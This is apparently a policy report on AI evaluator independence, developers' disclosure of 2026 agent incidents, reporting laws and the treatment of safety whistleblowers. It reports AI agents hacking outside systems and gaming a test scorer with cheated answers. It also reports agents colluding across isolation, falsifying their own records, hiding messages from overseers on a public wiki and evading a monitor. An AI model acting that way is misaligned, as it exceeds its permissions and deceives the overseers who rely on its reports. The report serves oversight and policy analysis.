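People have moved between AI companies, investment firms and government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Burns went from Anthropic to CAISI but was there for only four days. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. The first two people to lead AI policy in Trump's second term, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were venture capitalists. Both stepped down in 2026, though Sacks still sits on the president's technology advisory council.

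A list like this proves little by itself. Few people outside the large developers have worked on their most advanced models, so a government that refused to hire former employees would have trouble finding testers. The list also leaves out every official who stayed in government or went to a university. To show that officials had favoured a future employer, a researcher would have to compare their decisions about that company with their decisions about others. Tabakovic and Wollmann were able to do this with a million patent applications, but the American institute published only a few evaluations under Kelly, including the unfavourable one of an Anthropic model.

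Burns's removal also shows that a tie to a developer can count against an official. If Transformer is right about the reason, the White House's dislike of Anthropic deprived the centre of someone who understood the company's models. The investors raise a different concern because they made policy rather than tested models. Their backgrounds may help explain the administration's dislike of regulation, but they don't show who stopped the reports.

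### The British institute and the EU's AI Office

The UK AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers and relies on developers' cooperation for early access to models. In May 2024 it reported that all five of the language models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. It identified the models only by colours, so readers couldn't tell who had developed each one. A joint evaluation six months later named its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

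More recently, developers' own reports have included some of the institute's findings. Transformer points out that the reports OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. This is better than publishing nothing, but the developer writes the report, and readers can't see any of the institute's findings that the developer leaves out.

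The British institute is also close to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who used to work at OpenAI, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from a British intelligence agency. Yet UK AISI has not gone quiet as CAISI has, which suggests that closeness to developers and political leaders is not enough to silence a tester. However, Transformer puts UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's and its funding at almost six times, a lower estimate than the Associated Press gave. Money may help it keep developers' interest, because companies gain more from a tester that finds faults they have missed.

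The European Commission's AI Office doesn't need developers' goodwill in the same way, because it can demand documents and access to models under the EU's AI Act. But the act also requires the Commission to protect the trade secrets and source code it obtains. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if this helps to assess or reduce serious risks. A European official could therefore know much more about a model than a British official does, yet tell the public less.

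The AI Office also gets help from outside organisations, including METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR also works with UK AISI and belongs to a consortium run by the American institute's parent body. It has become the most important private evaluator of AI developers, so the terms on which they give it access matter more than usual.

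### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to a company's premises, tools and staff. He wanted the evaluators to report incidents and check whether companies kept their safety commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

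Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, says that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on AI risks. Staff may share nearly everything except customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (a model's internal design).

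Anthropic defends some secrecy by arguing that malicious people could use the information and that figures on computing power or training are commercially sensitive. Each of the three exclusions has an ordinary justification, but two could hide something important. If Anthropic's lawyers investigated an incident, for example, their notes might be privileged, and METR would have to establish the facts without them. A change in architecture could also affect how well anyone can monitor a model. Such information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, and one person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that companies and evaluators had argued over it.

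Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

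METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's model risk reports under narrower terms. For the first, METR (2025) read an unredacted copy, interviewed key employees and tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. For a later report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) again read the full text and assessed the extent of the redactions and the reasons Anthropic gave for them. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, but they know that someone outside the company has seen the redacted passages.

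Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than METR, the only one in the highest of its three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

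### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI first tried embedded evaluation with two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. According to the Reuters report *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, published by CNA, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the ones that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

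In the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report with valuable information about its own weaknesses, while the public got a broad summary. The two evaluators had agreed to this and had given OpenAI the right to remove sensitive information. They said that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions, and that they expected more transparency in future. Without such disclosure, readers can't tell whether a summary is short because the work was simple or because the company cut it.

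On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of the four projects would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which had been a main purpose of Amodei's proposal. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader task.

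The terms differ between assessors as well as between companies:

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | One researcher each for three weeks | Broad summary; no independent disclosure of redactions |
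| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and tests | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The rules on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff matter most for employees with concerns. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this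 limits its conclusions.

If an engineer who is not on the approved list knew that a monitor had failed for a week, she could not tell Apollo in any detail without letting her employer know they were talking. This would remove the deniability that Chassang and Padró i Miquel considered essential to protecting informants. An approved colleague could mention the failure more easily, but the company would know he was one of a few possible sources. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

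OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Some of these limits are reasonable, since an assessor who moves between rival companies could carry secrets between them, and an offhand remark may be wrong. But requiring evidence before publishing a remark would guard against errors without telling the company about the conversation in advance. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise of "employee-like access".

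Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what assessors examine. Calling Goodfire an "assessor" may also be misleading, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

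### How independent METR is

David Sacks has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. He was already a critic of the company, and in October 2025 had accused Jack Clark, one of its founders, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. Neither the dispute over their sincerity nor Sacks's hostility to the company settles whether METR can judge Anthropic fairly.

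METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano ran before he joined the government. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and other staff came from Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors, if applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

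The alleged financial link is less direct. The writer Kevin Bass claimed in September that Anthropic shares donated by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund charities that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not check the claim, but it cites a Forbes estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth more than $7 billion. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the charities named, replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Even if Bass has traced the money correctly, he would still need to show that it influenced METR's conclusions.

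METR accepts no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees. It relies on donations, including about $71 million in commitments it announced in August 2026. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It also sorts confidential information into six levels and limits which staff can see each one (METR, 2026). This protects developers' secrets and makes developers more willing to share information, but it also leaves fewer colleagues able to notice if an assessor has been too lenient.

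METR's published work is a better test of its independence than its funding. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the section on the danger of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both its original review and a second version that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, with an explanation of the differences. It had also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in March and found several new vulnerabilities, much as it later did at OpenAI. These findings suggest that METR does not always protect Anthropic, but they can't rule out milder favouritism, because nobody knows what an equally skilled evaluator without ties to Anthropic would have written.

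Refusing payment also solves only part of the problem. In the Gujarat experiment, factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, but developers still choose METR and give it the access and free use of models that its work requires. Anthropic lists financial and operational independence among its criteria for evaluators, and METR meets the financial criterion more easily than the operational one.

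Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors answer to the government, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them. But Anthropic can end METR's access, as Gyges points out, and so can OpenAI. Anthropic kept that access in place after the critical review in May, and five months later it gave METR the broadest access any evaluator has announced. Ending it now would attract attention, and METR could say what had happened. A developer that wanted less scrutiny would find it easier to agree to a narrower question for the next review.

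## How AI developers reported the incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers found that AI agents they were training or testing had broken into or misused other organisations' computer systems. The table lists the main dates, with a dash for any date missing from the accounts cited below.

| Developer and incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the party affected or a government | When the public heard | Who disclosed it first |
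|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, with early signs in late May | By 21 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | About 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI: German wiki | 11 May–2 July | Some weeks before 4 September | European Commission, by 7 September | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
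| OpenAI: US government sites | – | – | By 25 September | 25 September | OpenAI, though the press named the sites |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta: smaller cases | – | – | – | By early September | Meta |

### Who disclosed first

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, discovered the July attack itself and published a notice on 16 July blaming an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. By the time the two companies discussed the attack, around 20 July, Hugging Face had already called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff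 to the agents. They linked the agents to the attack the next day, and OpenAI (2026) admitted its part on 21 July. OpenAI told the public within about a day of learning that its agents were involved, so most of the delay came before it knew.

In the German case, OpenAI seems to have known about the incident without disclosing it. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had left one another messages on DseWiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site's moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues found the site in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had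 learned of the activity weeks earlier and kept it quiet, according to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*.

OpenAI's disclosure about US government sites is harder to classify. On 25 September the company announced that it had notified dozens of organisations, including governments and universities, whose websites its models might have affected. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Confirms Its AI Models Accessed US Government Websites* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources identified three of the sites, which belonged to the Securities and Exchange Commission, its service for investors and the Census Bureau. OpenAI confirmed this and said its models had taken only public information from them.

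Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta had also reported rogue agents by early September, as The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* mentions in passing.

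Developers were the first to disclose the incident publicly in three of the six cases, if the US government sites count as one of them. But Anthropic made its disclosure nine days after OpenAI's admission, and OpenAI announced its notifications after two months of questions from journalists and lawmakers. These disclosures are therefore weak evidence of what either company would have volunteered if nobody had asked.

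Nobody knows how many other incidents there were. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting was still voluntary. OpenAI accounts for four of the six cases, but this may reflect closer scrutiny rather than more misbehaviour. The company is reviewing its agents' test runs back to November 2025, and a similar review uncovered the Medicare breach. Outside researchers can't do the same for other developers, because they see only what agents leave on public websites.

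### The Medicare email

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach before anyone outside the company had found it. On 18 June an agent researching medical spending got into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent saw patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events after the breach using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. The email went to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and agency staff first read it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took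 the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public learned of it a few days later.

The government caused some of that last delay. On 18 September a ministerial adviser noticed press reports that OpenAI planned to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The agency's head of cybersecurity then said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". He may have had good reason, because his team was still checking whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted. But such an agreement would also have let the agency decide when the public learned that its portal had been insecure.

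The agency was the victim and did not regulate OpenAI, but the episode resembles what pessimists expect between a regulator and a firm, because publicity would have embarrassed both sides and one asked for joint control over it. The official briefing for the minister rated the breach "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications. Nobody had consulted the AI Safety Institute until a member of the minister's staff suggested it, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

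### What METR and Redwood added

On 26 August OpenAI published its full report on the Hugging Face attack. The same day, two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist published their own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did and how they reasoned.

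Wijk and colleagues' most useful finding was about why OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. They found that the models already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's July post had described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test and said they broke in to get the answers. A developer that believes its model was too eager to pass might simply remove the impossible questions, but a model that tries to deceive the examiner is a more serious problem to fix.

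They also found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but took part anyway.

Investigators reconstruct incidents from agents' records, so falsified records make incident reports harder to trust. In roughly 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified some of the entries. All the falsification they saw was on a small scale, and where the agents explained it, they had meant it for the scorer rather than for people. Wijk and colleagues also used AI models to help read the records, and Wijk told The Indian Express that these models were often swayed by the agents' reasoning and were "very credulous".

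OpenAI set narrow limits on the investigation, which concentrated on 7 to 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI had handled the matter, so it could not examine the delay. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in their report. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims.

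The public therefore depends on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) for an account of the weeks before the attack. OpenAI revealed that in late May one of its internal teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. That admission reflects badly on the company, and no outsider had the access to discover it. However, Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who opened an inquiry in September, complained that the company had "redacted many important details", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. His complaint does not contradict the statement by Wijk and colleagues, who vouched only for the questions they had studied.

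Access to OpenAI led to a more accurate public account of the attack within seven weeks, but not to the disclosure of the German case. OpenAI officials reportedly already knew about that case when the two reports appeared, and Von Arx and her colleagues found it without access to the company.

### How OpenAI explained the delays

OpenAI's explanations have varied by case. For the Hugging Face incident, it said that the people who saw the warning signs in May were not those who handled an outage caused by the agents in early July, and that the managers in charge of the response did not know about the message board. News of the 737 MAX's redesign had similarly failed to pass between FAA offices. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".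 Employees had also warned executives about weak monitoring before the attack.

OpenAI has since tried to show that it would notice such an attack sooner. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the records of the attack, its new monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an attack it had already studied closely.

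A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity on the German wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and so did not belong in a report on it. This explains why the August report left the activity out, but not why OpenAI published nothing else about it. Four people familiar with the matter said that some investigators at OpenAI wanted to look more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* reports that, after the activity was exposed, OpenAI acknowledged that agents had used wikis as improvised message boards and said the industry needed to be more open about such behaviour.

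OpenAI apologised for the Australian delay. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", which implies that OpenAI had been waiting until it knew more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised immediate notification in future and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

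The owner of a vulnerable website needs to know about the problem at once, even though waiting for certainty is reasonable in a laboratory. Waiting can also be a convenient excuse. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written with two other advocates for whistleblowers, quotes Sam Altman on the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." The article argues that under voluntary reporting a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. The German case fits that description better than the Australian one, in which OpenAI reported a breach that the victim had missed.

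### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The term covers four things:

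- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

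The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without names, much as Denmark's aviation authority does.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's act closely, but its reporting deadline is shorter. Developers must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

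The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines for a first report. These range from two days for disrupted infrastructure, through five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, to 15 days for lesser harms. Officials must keep secret any confidential information they receive.

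In each system, the deadline starts only once the developer notices the incident. A deadline helps in a case like Medicare, where OpenAI knew about the incident for weeks. It would not have helped during the two months when OpenAI's agents operated outside their test environment before the company understood what was happening. As the economic models suggested, a duty to report known faults can also give a firm a reason not to look for them. To counter this, a law would also have to require monitoring, or regulators would have to find some incidents themselves.

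### Which incidents these laws would cover

On a plain reading, California's definition would cover few of the incidents in the table. None is known to have killed or injured anyone or caused a billion dollars' damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. The Hugging Face agents evaded OpenAI's controls and tried to falsify their records during a test meant to measure hacking, not deceit. A regulator could argue that this meets the definition. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not the people monitoring them, and that the incident did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. Part of the evidence for the regulator's argument came from Wijk and colleagues, which suggests that a developer's first account may not be enough to determine whether an incident had to be reported.

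The German agents also discussed how to bypass restrictions and hide their behaviour, so the same clause might apply to them. The Medicare breach seems to fall outside it, because the known facts concern access to a government's data rather than deception of OpenAI. New York's act would probably lead to similar conclusions, but it was not in force when any of the incidents occurred.

European law is broader but less clear. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One possible gap is the act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a commentary by a training company, suggests that the act may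 not have required the report in the German case.

If he is right, OpenAI told the Commission more than it had to. But a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The date matters because a report that arrived weeks before the press found out would be evidence that developers tell a regulator about incidents while the public hears nothing, whereas one that arrived a day or two afterwards would suggest that publicity prompted it.

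OpenAI handled another case informally. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about an incident called "RubyGems" and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. The law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Officials may have learned all they needed to know from regular contact, but that contact may also have made a formal report seem unnecessary. If so, a later inquiry or court may have no document to compare with the facts. Of the AI cases, this one is closest to the friendly telephone call imagined at the start of this report, although nobody has shown that an official told OpenAI not to file.

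No U.S. federal law requires developers to report such incidents. Two days after OpenAI's admission in July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would give companies 15 days to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order them to slow or shut down a system. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

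The bill might still not cover the incident that preceded it. It applies only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only to systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The Hugging Face attack began inside a structured test, and an unreleased model led it. However, a court might decide that the incident occurred outside the test once the agents reached another company's servers. The exclusion for testing is sensible, because developers provoke dangerous behaviour in tests every day and reporting each instance would be useless. It could serve the same purpose if it ended as soon as a model affected a system whose owner had not agreed to the test.

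A proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell would fit the incidents of 2026 better. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), her framework would have developers promptly report material incidents, including loss of control over autonomous agents and failures of critical safeguards. Unlike California's clause on loss of control, it would not require that anyone be hurt, so it would cover more near misses, from which regulators in other industries have learned most.

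### Who writes the duty

Congress is also debating whether federal law should override, or pre-empt, state reporting laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create a federal duty to report AI incidents. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, audits and risk disclosure.

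Trahan has since changed her position. Under an outline she released on 19 November, the federal law would pre-empt only weaker state laws, so California or New York could still demand more. The new version would also expand incident reporting. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not accepted the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. She had not yet published the bill's text when Broadband Breakfast described the outline on 26 November.

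Critics have attributed a more restrictive draft to Anthropic, which often calls for regulation. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the company quietly circulated a federal bill that would stop states from requiring developers to report incidents, publish safety plans or undergo independent evaluation. By his reading, the leaked text would undo most of the main AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York. He also says that under the bill, the federal government could halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary persuaded a court in Washington that the danger was imminent.

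By Wiblin's account, Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence of the draft. Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and attributed the problem to communication. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the section on pre-emption so that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. As Wiblin describes them, neither change concerns incident reports. He urges Anthropic's staff to oppose the draft, but sees a respectable motive for part of it, because the company has reason to fear a law that gives a hostile administration wide discretion.

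A single national reporting duty has practical advantages. A developer that discovers an incident in January 2027 could face a deadline of 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California and perhaps five days in Europe, with different definitions of an incident. Its staff would have to spend time on forms that they should spend containing the damage. Lieu has offered the industry a choice between one federal rule and 50 state rules, though he too would reject a bill that stops states from going further.

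The experience of other industries suggests a reason to keep sending reports to more than one agency. When a single agency receives every report, an official who is friends with a developer, or a minister who wants to avoid bad news, can keep a report quiet. An office in Sacramento that receives the same report has no stake in that relationship. This protection is incomplete because California's reports are also confidential, but it is harder for either agency to claim that a report never existed when the other has a copy.

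The outlook changed in November, when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. They plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents during the new session, according to Lau and colleagues. House members from both parties have also formed a caucus to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and inform Congress. It will depend on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services.

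## What happened to AI employees who raised concerns

Much of what the public knows about how OpenAI handled the incidents of 2026 comes from people in or close to the company who spoke to journalists anonymously. Only a few employees of AI developers have raised safety concerns openly and then described what followed. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and their cases go back to 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

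Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. But as Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model shows, a threat can silence people even if no one carries it out, and departing employees couldn't know that OpenAI would let them keep their shares.

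In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to:

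- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against people who go public after other channels have failed.

All four of the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

The next month, OpenAI whistleblowers revealed that they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), they alleged that the company's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. SEC rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible breaches of securities law. The whistleblowers relied on this rule, which was meant to protect investors, because no similar rule covered warnings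 about AI. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to OpenAI, citing the complaint and press reports that the company had rushed a model's safety tests to meet a launch date (Grassley, 2024). OpenAI denied cutting corners.

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI told senators that it would no longer enforce employees' promises not to criticise it, unless the company had made the same promise in return, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The company also pointed to its new safety and security committee. These changes mainly helped people who had left, while current employees could still lose their jobs for raising concerns.

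### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted it was unclear what information they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the team that studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves.

*OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, relays the account he later gave. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and he shared it with the board after a security incident. The personnel department gave him a warning. He says that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was a major reason. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, which he described as normal practice at the company.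 OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

OpenAI may have fired Aschenbrenner for a real breach or used the document he shared as a pretext, and outsiders have only the two sides' accounts to go on. But he at least knew which document OpenAI objected to, so former colleagues could judge whether sharing it was unusual.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

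In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on "chain of thought", the notes that some models write as they work through a problem. The paper, which Wang co-wrote, argued that developers should preserve these notes because they help people see what a model is planning. By the summer of 2026, people at several companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal that developers agree not to use such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

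In August Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

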